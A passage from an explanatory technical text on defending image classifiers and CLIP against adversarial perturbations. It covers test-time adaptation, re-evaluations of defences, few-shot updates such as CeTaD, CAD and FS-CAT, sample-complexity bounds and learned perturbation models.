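Here p_k is the probability the model gives to class k. The entropy is zero when one class has all the probability, and highest when all classes are equally likely. The formula doesn't use the correct label y, so the defender can compute the entropy for any input and adjust the model to reduce it. According to Croce and colleagues, test-time adaptation has shown promising results on natural changes in the input, such as image corruptions. The model's top prediction is often still right in these cases, so making the model more confident in it helps. After a successful attack the top prediction is wrong, and greater confidence makes the error harder to undo.

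With two classes, let p be the probability of the wrong one and let u = log(p/(1 − p)), which is the difference between the model's two raw scores, or logits. The gradient of the entropy is

dH/du = −u · p · (1 − p)

Suppose the attack has raised p to 0.70, so that u is about 0.85. A gradient-descent step of size 1 adds 0.85 × 0.70 × 0.30, or about 0.18, to u, which brings u to about 1.03 and p to about 0.74. After ten steps, p is about 0.94. Each step pushes u further from zero, so if u starts on the wrong side of zero, the procedure never corrects the answer.

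The update can correct an error only with outside information, such as other views of the same image. Suppose the wrong class gets probabilities of 0.90, 0.30 and 0.25 on three crops of an attacked image. The average is about 0.48, so minimizing the entropy of the average narrowly favours the right class. But some methods first discard the views with the highest entropy. If only the most confident crop remains, the update starts from 0.90 and strengthens the wrong answer.

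If the update used the whole office log, the 9,992 ordinary pictures would largely determine the change. The update could then adjust the system to a new camera while doing nothing about the lamp. An attacker who can submit many inputs could also poison the update.

### Nine test-time defences under stronger attacks

Croce and colleagues used CIFAR-10 to re-test nine defences that either clean up each input or adapt the model as it classifies. In eight of the tests, the attacker had full knowledge of the defence and could change each pixel value by up to 8/255.

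Their main tool was an improved version of projected gradient descent. When a defence contained steps that blocked the gradient, they replaced those steps with a simple approximation. When a defence used randomness, they averaged the gradient over several runs. They also transferred attacks, computing them on one model and trying them on another. For one defence, they used an attack that needs only the label the model returns.

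| Defence | Attack | Originally reported | Re-tested | Model without the defence | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a differential-equation layer | Transferred | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| Corrects internal activations | Approximated gradient | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× |
| Lowers confidence in every class | Transferred, with approximation and averaging | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
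| Raises confidence in the model's own answer | Labels only | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| Makes altered copies agree | Approximated gradient | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| Removes signs of attack, using a jointly trained detector | Direct gradient | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
| Removes signs of attack, using a separate detector | Approximated gradient | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Reverses the perturbation (Mao and colleagues) | Approximated and averaged gradient | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
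| Denoises with a generative model | Averaged gradient | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |

The defence that corrects internal activations faced a weaker attack, limited to 2/255. The original paper reported about 50%, but Croce and colleagues got 34.5% when they repeated its test.

All nine defences did worse than reported, and four lost more than half of their reported robust accuracy. Five were added to models that already had adversarial training, and none of them made the model more robust, while four made it less robust. The generative denoiser raised an undefended model's robust accuracy from zero to 33.7%, but adversarial training could do better without extra computation for each classification. Lee and Kim later measured 33.48% for the same denoiser, so that result seems reliable.

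The defence that raises the model's confidence in its own answer changes the input instead of the model, but like the entropy example, it strengthens whichever answer is already ahead. Croce and colleagues explain that this can't correct a wrong decision. The defence appeared to give 79.2% robustness because very high confidence leaves almost no gradient for an attack to follow. An attack that uses only the labels doesn't need a gradient, and it reduced robustness to 66.6% with or without the defence.

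Computing time also matters to a defender who must respond quickly. If an ordinary classification takes 5 milliseconds, a method that takes 407 times as long needs about two seconds. A service could use the slower method only on the 1% of inputs that a detector flags, but its total computing time would still be about five times that of ordinary classification alone.

These results are from 2022, and Croce and colleagues did not rule out the whole approach. They recommended testing the complete defence with an attack designed for it, and checking that this attack does more damage than ordinary ones. Both checks are also useful for judging newer methods.

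### Adapting vision-language models since 2025

In 2025 and 2026, several groups developed test-time defences for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a ship", and chooses the closest. Test-time prompt tuning, or TPT, adjusts a few numbers that stand in for the words around the class name and leaves the model's weights unchanged. It makes many altered views of the image, keeps those whose predictions have the lowest entropy, averages those predictions, and adjusts these numbers to reduce the entropy of the average.

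Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Robustifying Vision-Language Models via Test-Time Prompt Adaptation* that relying on confidence is a mistake, because a model can be confidently wrong about an attacked view. Their method, RITA, makes 64 views of each image by cropping, resizing and flipping it. An attacker usually computes the perturbation for the original arrangement of pixels, so these changes disrupt the perturbation in some of the views.

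RITA then compares the whole set of views with four prompts for each class. It uses optimal transport, which finds the way to match two sets of points with the smallest total distance, and chooses the class with the smallest total. It also stores features from earlier inputs' views that had confident predictions, under their provisional labels, and includes them in later comparisons. RITA can therefore store features under the wrong class when a confident prediction is wrong.

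Zhu and colleagues tested RITA on eight image collections at two attack strengths, one four times the other. The table gives averages for one version of CLIP. R-TPT is an earlier variant of prompt tuning designed to resist attacks.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, weaker attack | Robust accuracy, stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP alone | 53.2% | 1.8% | 0.1% |
| TPT | 61.7% | 39.3% | 21.9% |
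| R-TPT | 61.1% | 50.5% | 33.1% |
| Average over altered views | 61.1% | 51.6% | 33.8% |
| RITA | 62.0% | 52.7% | 35.0% |

RITA has the best score in every column, but averaging the predictions over the altered views comes within 1.2 points of it on both attacks. Most of the protection therefore seems to come from the views, and little from adapting to them. TPT does much worse than plain averaging, as one would expect if selecting confident views and reducing entropy can strengthen wrong answers. On CLIP with an older type of image network, TPT scored only 2.1% under the weaker attack, compared with 45.2% for plain averaging and 46.4% for RITA.

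In the main tests, Zhu and colleagues computed the attacks on undefended CLIP. They also tried an attack that took the altered views into account. RITA's robust accuracy was 53.4% under this attack, slightly higher than the 52.7% under the ordinary attack, so this result fails the second check that Croce and colleagues recommended. An attacker who also targeted the prompt update and the stored features might do considerably more damage.

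Other work on CLIP also assumes that the attacker knows the model's weights but not that there is a defence. Under this assumption, *FPT-Noise* (2025), which adds noise tailored to each image, reports an average gain of 52.41 points in robust accuracy over plain CLIP and a loss of 1.12 points in clean accuracy. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) tests several defences in the same way and calls the scenario realistic, because CLIP is public while the defence in a particular service may not be. The assumption is reasonable for attacks that began before the defence was in place, but less so the longer the attacker watches attempts fail. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025), which also alters each image before classification, acknowledges that attacks designed for a test-time defence can get around it.

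A fixed defence can also fail when the same kind of attack gets stronger. *ReACT-CLIP* (2026) tested TTE, a defence that transforms the image before classification. TTE had the highest clean accuracy of the methods compared, but its robust accuracy fell to single digits when the attacker could change pixel values by 4/255, and almost to zero at 16/255. As with the mismatched diffusion model, the weakness did not show in clean accuracy. ReACT-CLIP's own method, which adjusts its response to each input, did much better than TTE from 1/255 upwards, without using the attack's strength as an input.

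RITA takes 1.76 seconds per image, so on comparable hardware it would take about five hours to process the office's 10,000 pictures and about 20 days to process a million inputs. A defender could run it only on flagged pictures and have provisional labels within minutes. But Zhu and colleagues tested only attacks that make small changes to individual pixel values. Cropping and flipping can disrupt those changes, whereas a flipped picture of the intruder still shows the lamp's light, coming from the other side.

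## Updating an image classifier from a few labelled attacks

Once somebody has checked and labelled some of the attacked inputs, the defender can train the model on them. The training may take only minutes, and it requires neither the attack's formula nor the clean inputs. The update methods CeTaD and CAD have produced large gains, CeTaD from ten attacked images and CAD from ten per class, although theoretical work suggests that robust learning takes far more data than ordinary learning.

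### How much data robust learning needs

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studies an artificial problem with two classes, +1 and −1. Each example is a list of d numbers. Examples scatter around an unknown list θ in class +1 and around −θ in class −1. The entries of θ have a typical size of 1, but the random noise on each number can be much larger, up to a constant times d^(1/4).

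Despite the noise, one labelled example is enough to classify new, unaltered examples with at most 1% error. Now let an attacker shift each number by up to ε. Schmidt and colleagues proved that every learning method then has an expected error close to one half, no better than guessing, if the number of examples n satisfies

n ≤ c · ε² · √d / log d

Here c is a constant whose value they did not specify. They also showed that averaging a number of examples proportional to ε²√d is enough to produce a robust classifier, so the bound is nearly tight.

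Suppose θ has 10,000 entries, each +1 or −1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 6. The defender multiplies a single example by its label and uses the result as the weights of a linear classifier. On new examples, the score for the correct class averages 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 3,650, so it falls below zero, causing an error, less than 1% of the time.

But the noise in that one example inflates the weights to an average size of about 4.9 instead of 1. An attacker who can shift each of the 10,000 numbers by 0.25 can then lower the score by about 12,100, which makes the classifier get roughly 70% of examples wrong. If the defender averages five examples, much of the noise cancels, so the same attack lowers the score by only about 5,700 and the error under attack drops to around 1%.

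Five is still a small number, but the bound grows with √d. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, so for the same ε the bound is about seven times as large, ignoring the logarithm. The attack can also be simple, since the proof uses one fixed alteration for each class, which need not depend on the classifier.

Experiments on real images were consistent with this. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier got nearly all of its training images right under attack, but only 47% of the test images. Without an attack, it got about 87% of the test images right. On SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs, accuracy on unaltered images levelled off with fewer training images than accuracy under attack did. The 47% figure dates from 2018, and by 2022 Croce and colleagues were testing an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier with 66.6% accuracy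 under attack.

The theorem applies to someone who knows nothing about the classes and learns them from n clean examples. A defender with a deployed classifier has already learned the classes from the original training set (50,000 images for CIFAR-10), so the new examples only have to supply information about the attack. A few pictures might be enough if the attack has two unknowns, such as the strength and direction of a lamp. If the attacker computes a new pattern for each image, even ten examples may give little information about the next pattern.

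Schmidt and colleagues also found a case where the right prior knowledge removes the need for extra data. In their second model, every number is +1 or −1, much as the pixels of a scanned digit are nearly all black or white. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to become robust, but a classifier that first rounds each number to +1 or −1 needs no more examples than ordinary learning does, because an attacker who shifts each number by less than 1 cannot change its sign. A large network pretrained on other data may contain similarly useful knowledge about photographs. The theorem doesn't show whether it does, so the case for few-shot updates depends on experiments.

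### CeTaD: a correction in front of a frozen classifier

Wu and colleagues designed CeTaD for a service that has to respond quickly and cannot change its classifier. They put a second network in front of it, a transformer that has already been through training on a large amount of other data. Transformers are the type of network behind most language models. This one takes in the image x′ and produces a correction D_φ(x′) of the same size, and the classifier then receives the sum of the two. With n labelled examples, the defender solves

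min over φ of (1/n) · Σ ℓ( f_θ(x′_i + D_φ(x′_i)), y_i )

Training keeps the classifier's weights θ fixed and changes only φ, a small set of the transformer's parameters. To adjust φ, the defender has to backpropagate the loss gradient through the classifier, so the method works only where the defender can compute that gradient.

This loss doesn't require the corrected image to resemble the clean input, so a good score doesn't show that CeTaD has undone the attacker's change. The same was true of Mao and colleagues' corrections.

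Training a whole transformer on ten images would almost certainly overfit, meaning that the network would learn those ten images and little that applies to others. CeTaD therefore changes only the normalization layers. Such a layer takes an internal feature h, subtracts the mean m, divides by the standard deviation s, and then applies a scale a and an offset b:

h′ = a · (h − m)/s + b

The update changes only a and b, which strengthen or weaken features that the transformer already computes with its pretrained weights. Each of the 12 layers has two normalization steps, and each step has a scale and an offset for each of 768 features, giving 36,864 parameters in total. That is still nearly 3,700 parameters for each of the ten images.

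With ten labelled attacked images from CIFAR-10 and about 14 minutes of training, robust accuracy rose from 0% to 44.34%. Clean accuracy fell from 93.75% to 68.75%.

The speed is valuable. At the earlier example's rate of 80 successful attacks an hour, about 19 succeed in 14 minutes. The 44.34% accuracy is also far above the 10% expected from random guessing among ten classes, so the system learned something from the ten images that carried over to others.

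The loss of 25 points in clean accuracy is a serious drawback when attacks are rare. If a million inputs include ten attacks, the update corrects about four of them and adds about 250,000 mistakes on ordinary inputs. If every mistake counts equally, CeTaD improves overall accuracy only when more than 36% of inputs are attacked. The service could apply CeTaD only to inputs that a detector flags. If the detector wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary inputs, CeTaD would still add about 2,500 mistakes per million, which might be acceptable if a successful attack does a lot of damage.

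The test set behind these figures appears to contain only 512 images. All three percentages correspond to whole numbers of images out of 512, as do the accuracies for DiffPure in the same paper (0.59% is 3 images). If so, 44.34% is 227 correct answers, with a margin of error of about four points either way. That margin covers only the choice of test images. Training on a different ten images could also change the result, possibly by more because there are so few.

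CeTaD did better when the ten images covered all ten classes than when they were drawn at random, which leaves three or four classes without an example on average. Adding a few clean images to the training set also helped, probably because a loss computed only on attacked images doesn't penalize a correction that reduces accuracy on clean ones. Clean images are also the easiest examples for a defender to add, because the original training set is full of them.

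CeTaD's results were weak against StAdv, which shifts pixels. If an attacker adds a fixed pattern to a picture, a defence can cancel it by adding the reverse, but a correction for shifted pixels has to follow every edge in the picture. That is perhaps too much to learn from ten examples by rescaling existing features. DiffPure with matching data reached 71.88% against the same attack.

These tests use attacks on the classifier as it was before the update. Wu and colleagues separately ran a harder test, in which the attacker attacks again after the update.

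### CAD: a new set of classes for every attack

*Continual Adversarial Defense* (Wang, Ling and colleagues, 2023; the figures here come from the 2025 revision) introduced CAD, which also leaves the original classifier unchanged. CAD adds a second classifier, the defence model, dedicated to classifying attacked images. A small third network sets the weight given to each classifier for a given input.

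Before deployment, the defender trains the defence model on attacked versions of the whole training set, using one known attack, projected gradient descent (PGD). New attacks then arrive one after another. For each, the defender receives ten attacked images per class with their correct labels. The method deals with new attacks in four ways.

**Separate labels for each attack.** If there are N classes, an image of class y under the i-th new attack gets the label

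y⁽ⁱ⁾ = y + N · i

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, numbered 0 to 9, and cat is class 3. A cat under the first new attack becomes class 13, and a cat under the fourth becomes class 43. The last layer of the defence model gains ten outputs for each attack. The system picks the class with the highest output, divides its number by 10 and keeps the remainder, so 43 becomes 3. If the model confuses a cat under one attack with a cat under another, the answer is still "cat".

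This lets the model treat attacked cats as several groups that may be represented quite differently inside the network. The defender first drops any example that the system already classifies correctly. The defender then freezes the part of the network that computes features and trains only the outputs for the new attack, for four passes over the remaining examples.

**Reserved space.** With only ten images per class, the new outputs can overfit, especially if the features of the existing classes already fill the available space. CAD prepares for this during the initial training. It creates N reserved classes for each expected attack, or 80 for eight attacks on CIFAR-10. It then mixes the internal features of two attacked images from different classes, such as a cat and a ship, and trains the model to put the mixture in a reserved class. It also trains the model to put real attacked images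 in their own classes. This makes the existing classes more compact and keeps the space between them free for later attacks. The new outputs start from those of the reserved classes instead of random values.

The defender has to choose how many classes to reserve before knowing how many attacks will come. Wang, Ling and colleagues argue from tests with simulated attacks that the defender will eventually stop needing new classes.

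**Stored averages.** Training on a new attack can shift the boundaries between older classes. Keeping all the old examples would prevent much of this but takes memory, so CAD stores one prototype for each class under each attack, the average of the features of its ten images. Each update also trains on these prototypes, with half the weight of the new examples. Old prototypes remain usable because the features are frozen, so the network would still compute the same averages from the same images.

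Storing averages instead of images saves a lot of space. Ten images of 224 by 224 pixels contain about 1.5 million values. A ResNet-50, the network that Wang, Ling and colleagues used for larger images, normally represents an image with 2,048 features. After nine attacks on 100 classes, the stored averages would take up about as much space as 12 images.

**Weighing the two classifiers.** For each input, a four-layer network produces one weight for the original classifier and one for the defence model, and the system adds their scores in that proportion. The defender trains this network once, at the start, on artificially altered images rather than on particular attacks, so that it learns to separate clean images from attacked ones in general. It works like the detectors discussed earlier, except that it shifts weight between the two classifiers instead of flagging attacks.

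### What CAD achieved

The main test used ImageNet-100, which consists of 100 ImageNet classes with 100 test images each. The test began with PGD and then introduced eight more attacks one at a time. The table gives accuracy as a fraction from 0 to 1. TRADES and MeanSparse are adversarially trained classifiers, and ADP and LoRID are purifiers. The last row is a version of CAD with a separate defence model for each attack and no limit on examples or memory.

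| Defence | Lowest of nine attacks | Highest of nine attacks | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.000 | 0.002 | 0.898 |
| TRADES | 0.455 | 0.496 | 0.762 |
| MeanSparse | 0.693 | 0.718 | 0.788 |
| ADP | 0.718 | 0.772 | 0.741 |
| LoRID | 0.748 | 0.783 | 0.740 |
| CAD | 0.819 | 0.837 | 0.881 |
| CAD, unlimited examples | 0.820 | 0.843 | 0.878 |

CAD has the best scores of any method that uses few or no examples, and it loses only 1.7 points of clean accuracy. By the same calculation as for CeTaD, it improves overall accuracy once about 2% of inputs are attacked. If ten in a million inputs were attacks, it would add about 17,000 mistakes on clean inputs.

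A second test, on CIFAR-10, used attacks that differ more from one another. Some change every pixel value slightly, others limit the total size of the change, and OnePixel and SparseFool alter only a few pixels. The score after each update is the average accuracy over all attacks so far. It starts at 0.945, when PGD is the only attack. The table compares these scores with those of the unlimited version of CAD and of OrCo with an addition called ADBS, which was the strongest of the other continual-learning methods tested.

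| New attack | CAD | OrCo with ADBS | CAD, unlimited examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. SNIM | 0.891 | 0.872 | 0.955 |
| 2. VNIM | 0.905 | 0.866 | 0.951 |
| 3. CW | 0.841 | 0.823 | 0.952 |
| 4. DeepFool | 0.848 | 0.818 | 0.949 |
| 5. EAD | 0.811 | 0.803 | 0.953 |
| 6. EADEN | 0.821 | 0.795 | 0.946 |
| 7. OnePixel | 0.828 | 0.790 | 0.960 |
| 8. SparseFool | 0.782 | 0.753 | 0.952 |

CAD's average falls from 0.945 to 0.782 over eight further attacks, while the unlimited version stays near 0.95. The largest single drop comes with CW, the first attack in the sequence that limits the change by L2 distance. Wang, Ling and colleagues acknowledge that a widening range of attacks remains a serious problem for such methods.

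Average accuracy was 0.828 over the first eight attacks and 0.782 over all nine, but these averages don't show how the loss divides between new and old attacks. If accuracy on the first eight had stayed the same, accuracy on SparseFool would be only about 41%. If the model did better than that on SparseFool, it must have lost accuracy on earlier attacks. Some forgetting would be unsurprising, though CAD clearly limits it, since a plain version without these protections ended with error rates above 50% on both PGD and CW.

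Wang, Ling and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time in a shorter test, with PGD followed by CW, EAD and OnePixel.

| Version | Average accuracy after all four attacks | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.853 | 0.958 |
| Without reserved space | 0.718 | 0.958 |
| Without stored averages | 0.785 | 0.958 |
| Without the weighing network | 0.853 | 0.559 |

The reserved space adds the most accuracy under attack, 13.5 points. It is also the part the defender cannot add after the attack has begun, because it shapes the initial training. A defender who adopts CAD during an attack would first have to train a defence model on the full training set.

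The last row shows why CAD keeps its clean accuracy when CeTaD does not. The defence model alone gets only 55.9% of clean images right, and the weighing network recovers the rest by sending them to the original classifier. Accuracy under attack is the same to three decimals with and without the weighing network, so it must have sent nearly all the attacked images to the defence model. If an attack caused the network to treat its images as clean, they would go to the original classifier, which gets almost none of them right.

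### Ten per class can be a thousand images

Ten examples per class comes to 100 labelled images for each new attack on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 on ImageNet-100. At a minute and a half per image, one person would need 25 hours to label 1,000. The defender would also have to wait for enough attacks to arrive. If each one hits a class at random, all 100 classes will have ten examples after about 2,000 attacks. At 80 successful attacks an hour, that adds another 25 hours, even if the defender notices every one.

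Real attacks may never cover all the classes. The pictures of the intruder with the lamp are all labelled "unknown", so CAD would have no examples of employees in similar light to train on.

The examples in the experiments were also convenient because Wang, Ling and colleagues made them by attacking images from the training set, so the classifier had already learned the clean versions. A deployed classifier normally receives attacked versions of images it was not trained on.

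### How new the new attacks were

All nine attacks on ImageNet-100 belong to one family. Each follows the model's gradient to find a small change to make to every pixel value. MIM adds momentum to the steps, NIM looks ahead before each step, and VMIM and VNIM smooth out variations in the gradient. The defence model has already trained on PGD, the best-known of these attacks, using the entire training set.

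That training gives the model much of its accuracy under new attacks before it sees any examples of them. On CIFAR-10, the defence model classified between 70.8% and 72.8% of images correctly under four related attacks it had not seen. Updates on four other members of the family raised the average over these attacks from 71.9% to 77.0%. The ImageNet-100 results don't include accuracy just before each update, so the examples may account for only a small part of the roughly 82% that CAD reached.

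The version with unlimited examples supports this reading. On ImageNet-100 it beats the ordinary version by less than one point on average, so the extra examples helped little. On the more varied CIFAR-10 attacks, the gap grows to 17 points. Ten examples per class are nearly as good as unlimited examples when the new attack resembles an old one, but much worse when it doesn't. Dai and colleagues describe a deployment of the second kind, where a company has trained against small pixel changes and a research group then publishes a spatial attack.

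The comparison with other defences is uneven too. CAD and the purifiers faced attackers who knew the original classifier's architecture and training data but didn't know there was a defence. This setting doesn't work for adversarial training, where the defended model is itself the target, so Wang, Ling and colleagues tested the adversarially trained baselines against black-box attacks, which don't use the model's internal details. CAD's 12-point lead over MeanSparse therefore comes from comparing scores under two kinds of attack. Its 5.7-point lead over LoRID is easier to interpret, though LoRID doesn't use any attacked examples.

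As with the CLIP defences, the longer CAD is in service, the less plausible it is that an attacker doesn't know about it. Kim and Lee (2025), in *Exploring Cross-Stage Adversarial Transferability in Class-Incremental Continual Learning*, studied classifiers that learn new classes in stages, the technique that CAD adapts. Later-stage models were highly vulnerable to attacks computed on an earlier one, partly because each stage resembled the one before, and existing defences based on adversarial training did not help enough. Kim and Lee did not test CAD, but its feature network does not change between updates, so an attacker with a copy of an old version would know most of the current one.

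### Follow-up work since 2025

CAD is one of several attempts to keep a defence up to date through a series of attacks. *Defense Without Forgetting* (Zhou and Hua, 2024) proposed a method that replays artificial versions of earlier data. *Sustainable Self-evolution Adversarial Training* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced SSEAT, which has become a standard baseline. Research on continual adversarial training has often assumed that many attacked images are available for every new attack.

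*Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training* (2025) sends each input to the specialized parts of the network that suit it. This routing alone brought modest gains and did not stop the forgetting. Replaying information about earlier features helped the model retain what it had learned, as CAD's stored averages also did. For each dataset, the method stores only the mean of the features and their covariance, a measure of how they vary together.

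Some papers use "few-shot" to mean that there are few images, even though the supply of attacks on them is unlimited. *DAC-LoRA* (2025) adapts a vision-language model with 4 or 16 images per class, but generates its own PGD attacks on those images and makes them stronger as training goes on. The defender must therefore know the attack's formula.

*Robustness Under Data Scarcity* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents FS-CAT, the closest successor to CAD. FS-CAT is designed for a small number of attacked examples per stage, and it trains a single classifier instead of keeping the original beside a defence model. One part of its loss pushes clean images away from the boundaries between classes, and another balances training across attacks.

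FS-CAT preserves earlier defences by describing the features from each past attack with a Gaussian mixture (a set of overlapping clouds of points) and drawing artificial features from it during later updates. CAD uses a single average, which gives the centre of a group but not its spread or shape. In *Supplementary Materials for “Robustness Under Data Scarcity”* (2026), features drawn from the mixture were closer to those of real attacked images than features drawn from a single cloud. For PGD, the distance was 0.92 with the mixture and 1.55 with the single cloud.

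The supplement includes tests closer to what a defender would really collect. The full ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so ten images from each would be 10,000 images per attack. In two of the tests, examples of each attack came from only ten randomly chosen classes. In the harder of the two, each of those classes supplied between zero and ten images, about 50 in total. The table gives the average accuracy over five attacks.

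| Source of the examples | FS-CAT, attacked | FS-CAT, clean | SSEAT, attacked | SSEAT, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 classes | 35.1% | 62.2% | 30.6% | 51.1% |
| Ten classes | 30.0% | 58.6% | 22.7% | 42.0% |
| Ten classes, 0–10 images each | 26.0% | 53.2% | 18.7% | 38.9% |

The attacks came in a different order in the first row, so the rows are not perfectly comparable. Even so, FS-CAT kept roughly three quarters of its accuracy under attack when the examples covered only 1% of the classes. Something it learned from those classes may have carried over to the other 990. Or most of the robustness may have been there before the update, as with CAD and the relatives of PGD. The table has no pre-update scores to rule this out.

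Results were again worse with more attacks. After ten attacks in sequence, FS-CAT averaged 26.5% accuracy under attack and 50.3% on clean images. It needs only 0.1% less computation than SSEAT, and the computation figures don't measure how many minutes an update takes.

Some of the numbers are also reason for caution. One comparison shows higher accuracy when the attacker can change pixel values by 16/255 than by 8/255, probably because somebody swapped the labels. Every method in that comparison also has higher accuracy after 50 attack steps than after 20, although more steps should do at least as much damage. On CIFAR-10, one baseline scored 67.68% under PGD and 63.54% under FGSM, even though PGD takes many steps and FGSM takes only one. The model learned to resist FGSM first and may have partly forgotten it, which could explain the difference. But the same pattern could arise if the attacks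 were computed on a different model, in which case all the scores would be higher than they would be against an attacker with access to the defended model.

The supplement leaves adaptive attacks, which change in response to the defence, to future research. It tests only already published attacks, so its results are better evidence of how the defence handles a shortage of examples than of how it handles a method nobody has seen.

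## Generating more attack examples from a few

CeTaD, CAD and FS-CAT all learn directly from the defender's attacked images. A defender could instead use those images to learn what changes the attack makes, then make the same changes to the original training data. Dai and colleagues define an update as an algorithm that takes the training data, the attacks known in advance and the attacked inputs received so far. One way to combine these inputs is with a perturbation model, a generative model of the changes an attack makes.

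Let q be such a model and δ a change sampled from it. The defender adds δ to a clean training image x, which already has a correct label y, and solves

min over θ of E [ ℓ(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

where the average E runs over the training data and the samples from q. With the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and ten samples for each, this produces 500,000 labelled attacked images. Nobody has to label the attacked inputs, because every label comes from the training set. The labels stay correct as long as the change doesn't alter what a person would see.

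At the office door, the defender could isolate the lamp's light and apply it to photographs of every employee and many strangers. The intruder's face would then stop being a useful clue, and the model would have to learn to ignore the light.

To generate more examples from a few attacked inputs, the defender must know that they are attacked, separate the attack's change from the original picture, and find a change that also works on other pictures. Many attacks compute a new pattern for each image, so a pattern that makes a classifier mistake one cat for a ship may not change how it classifies a truck.

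Another problem with the lamp is that its formula, x′ = x · (1 + a·g), gives a difference of x′ − x = a·x·g, which contains the man's face as well as the light. Adding this difference to an employee's photograph would lay a faint image of his face over hers. The ratio x′/x = 1 + a·g contains only the light. The defender therefore has to choose the right form for the change before fitting anything to it.

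### Patterns learned from the classifier

In 2017, two groups trained networks to produce universal perturbations, which are single patterns that fool a classifier on most images. Mopuri, Ojha and colleagues (2017), in *NAG*, built a generator that turns ten random numbers into a pattern. The pattern changes each pixel value by at most 10 of the 255 steps in an image file. The classifier's weights stay fixed while the generator learns to minimize

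−log(1 − p_c(x + δ)) − d( f(x + δ), f(x + δ*) )

Here c is the classifier's answer on the clean image, and p_c(x + δ) is the probability it gives that answer after the pattern δ is added. The first term is 2.30 if that probability is still 90%, and 0.11 if it has dropped to 10%. The second term measures the distance d between the classifier's outputs under two different patterns, δ and δ*. It rewards variety, since the generator could otherwise keep producing the same effective pattern.

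The generator needed 10,000 clean images and no attacked ones. Mopuri and colleagues trained one generator for each of seven classifiers, and the generated patterns changed the classifier's answer on 78% to 96% of test images.

Hayes and Danezis (2017), in *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models*, trained what they called a universal adversarial network, which takes 100 random numbers and outputs a pattern. Its loss compares the probability of the classifier's original answer with that of the strongest alternative and adds a penalty for large patterns. They found that a network producing varied patterns did as much damage as one trained to produce a single pattern.

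Both methods require the classifier's gradients and images like those it was trained on, which a defender normally has. But they learn the classifier's weaknesses, not a particular attacker's method. If trained against the office's face-recognition system, either network would produce patterns of small pixel changes, and nothing in its training would lead it to reproduce the light of a lamp. The defender could train the system on these patterns before any attack, but that training would not use the eight pictures from the door.

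### Changes learned from pairs

Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, learned from examples of the change itself. Their method takes pairs, each made up of a clean image x and an altered version x′, and fits a conditional variational autoencoder. This consists of three networks:

- The encoder sees both images and describes the change with a list of numbers z, or more exactly with a normal distribution over such lists.
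- The prior network sees only the clean image and outputs the distribution of z to expect for it.
- The decoder g takes the clean image and z, and tries to rebuild the altered image.

Training maximizes

E [ log p(x′ | z, x) ] − KL( q(z | x′, x) ‖ p(z | x) )

The first term is high when the decoder rebuilds x′ accurately. The second term penalizes the gap between the encoder's distribution and the prior network's. Without it, the encoder could encode each change as a z that the prior network would almost never produce, and new samples would look nothing like the real changes.

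After training, the defender can pick a z and apply the same kind of change to any clean image. The prior network gives a mean μ(x) and a spread σ(x), and the learned set of altered images is

S(x) = { g(z, x) : z = μ(x) + σ(x) · u, ‖u‖₂ ≤ ε }

Wong and Kolter set ε to the largest value the encoder needs for any pair in a held-out sample. The defender can then use S(x) in place of the unknown attack space T(x). Projected gradient descent searches over u instead of pixel values, so the defender can again train on the worst change for each image.

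They proved that a good enough training score guarantees that the set contains a close match for each real altered image and gives such images a reasonable probability. The set may also contain changes that no attacker could make, and nothing in the training objective rules this out. They consider a set that is too large safer than one that is too small.

The main experiment used 12 common corruptions of CIFAR-10 images, including blur, fog and compression. The table compares several ways of training a classifier. "Unfamiliar" refers to three corruptions left out of training. The last column gives accuracy when an attacker searches the learned set for the worst change within a radius of 10.2.

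| Training | Clean | Corrupted | Unfamiliar | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 67.0% | 68.1% | 10.1% |
| On the corrupted images | 90.6% | 87.7% | 85.0% | 17.8% |
| On random samples from the learned set | 94.5% | 90.5% | 89.6% | 43.4% |
| On the worst changes in the learned set | 94.6% | 90.3% | 89.9% | 55.6% |

Samples from the learned set were more useful for training than the corrupted images used to learn that set, even on corruptions the model had never seen. The worst-case column favours the last two rows because the test searches the same set that those classifiers trained on. The columns for real corruptions don't have this problem, and they show a gain of three to five points.

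A second experiment, similar to the lamp example, used photographs of about a thousand scenes under 25 lightings. The task was to label the materials in each picture. Training on the worst lighting in the learned set gave 35.4% accuracy in the worst case, compared with 27.1% for training directly on the photographs. Under ordinary changes of lighting, direct training was better, at 45.2% compared with 41.7%.

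These models were fitted to far more data than a defender would have. The CIFAR-10 experiment used 600,000 altered images, 12 for each training image. Fitting the model took 22 hours on one graphics card and training the classifier took another 28, more than twice the one-day response window in the earlier example. Newer hardware would shorten this time, but a defender would still need the pairs of original and altered images.

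On handwritten digits that had been rotated, resized and moved, one altered copy of each image worked about as well as an unlimited number. That still made about 59,000 pairs, so the result shows only that the method doesn't need many altered copies per image. The model also fitted these changes better than it fitted unstructured pixel noise, which many attacks on images resemble.

### Noise learned from a known attack

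Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Adversarial Data Using Perturbation Forgery*, used a much simpler model. They wanted to train a detector, so the only labels they needed were "clean" and "attacked". They run a known attack, FGSM, on clean images and subtract the originals, which leaves the noise that the attack added. From 1,000 of these noise images, they estimate a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each pixel value varies and which values vary together. For each batch of training images, they change both at random:

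μ_i = μ + α · m

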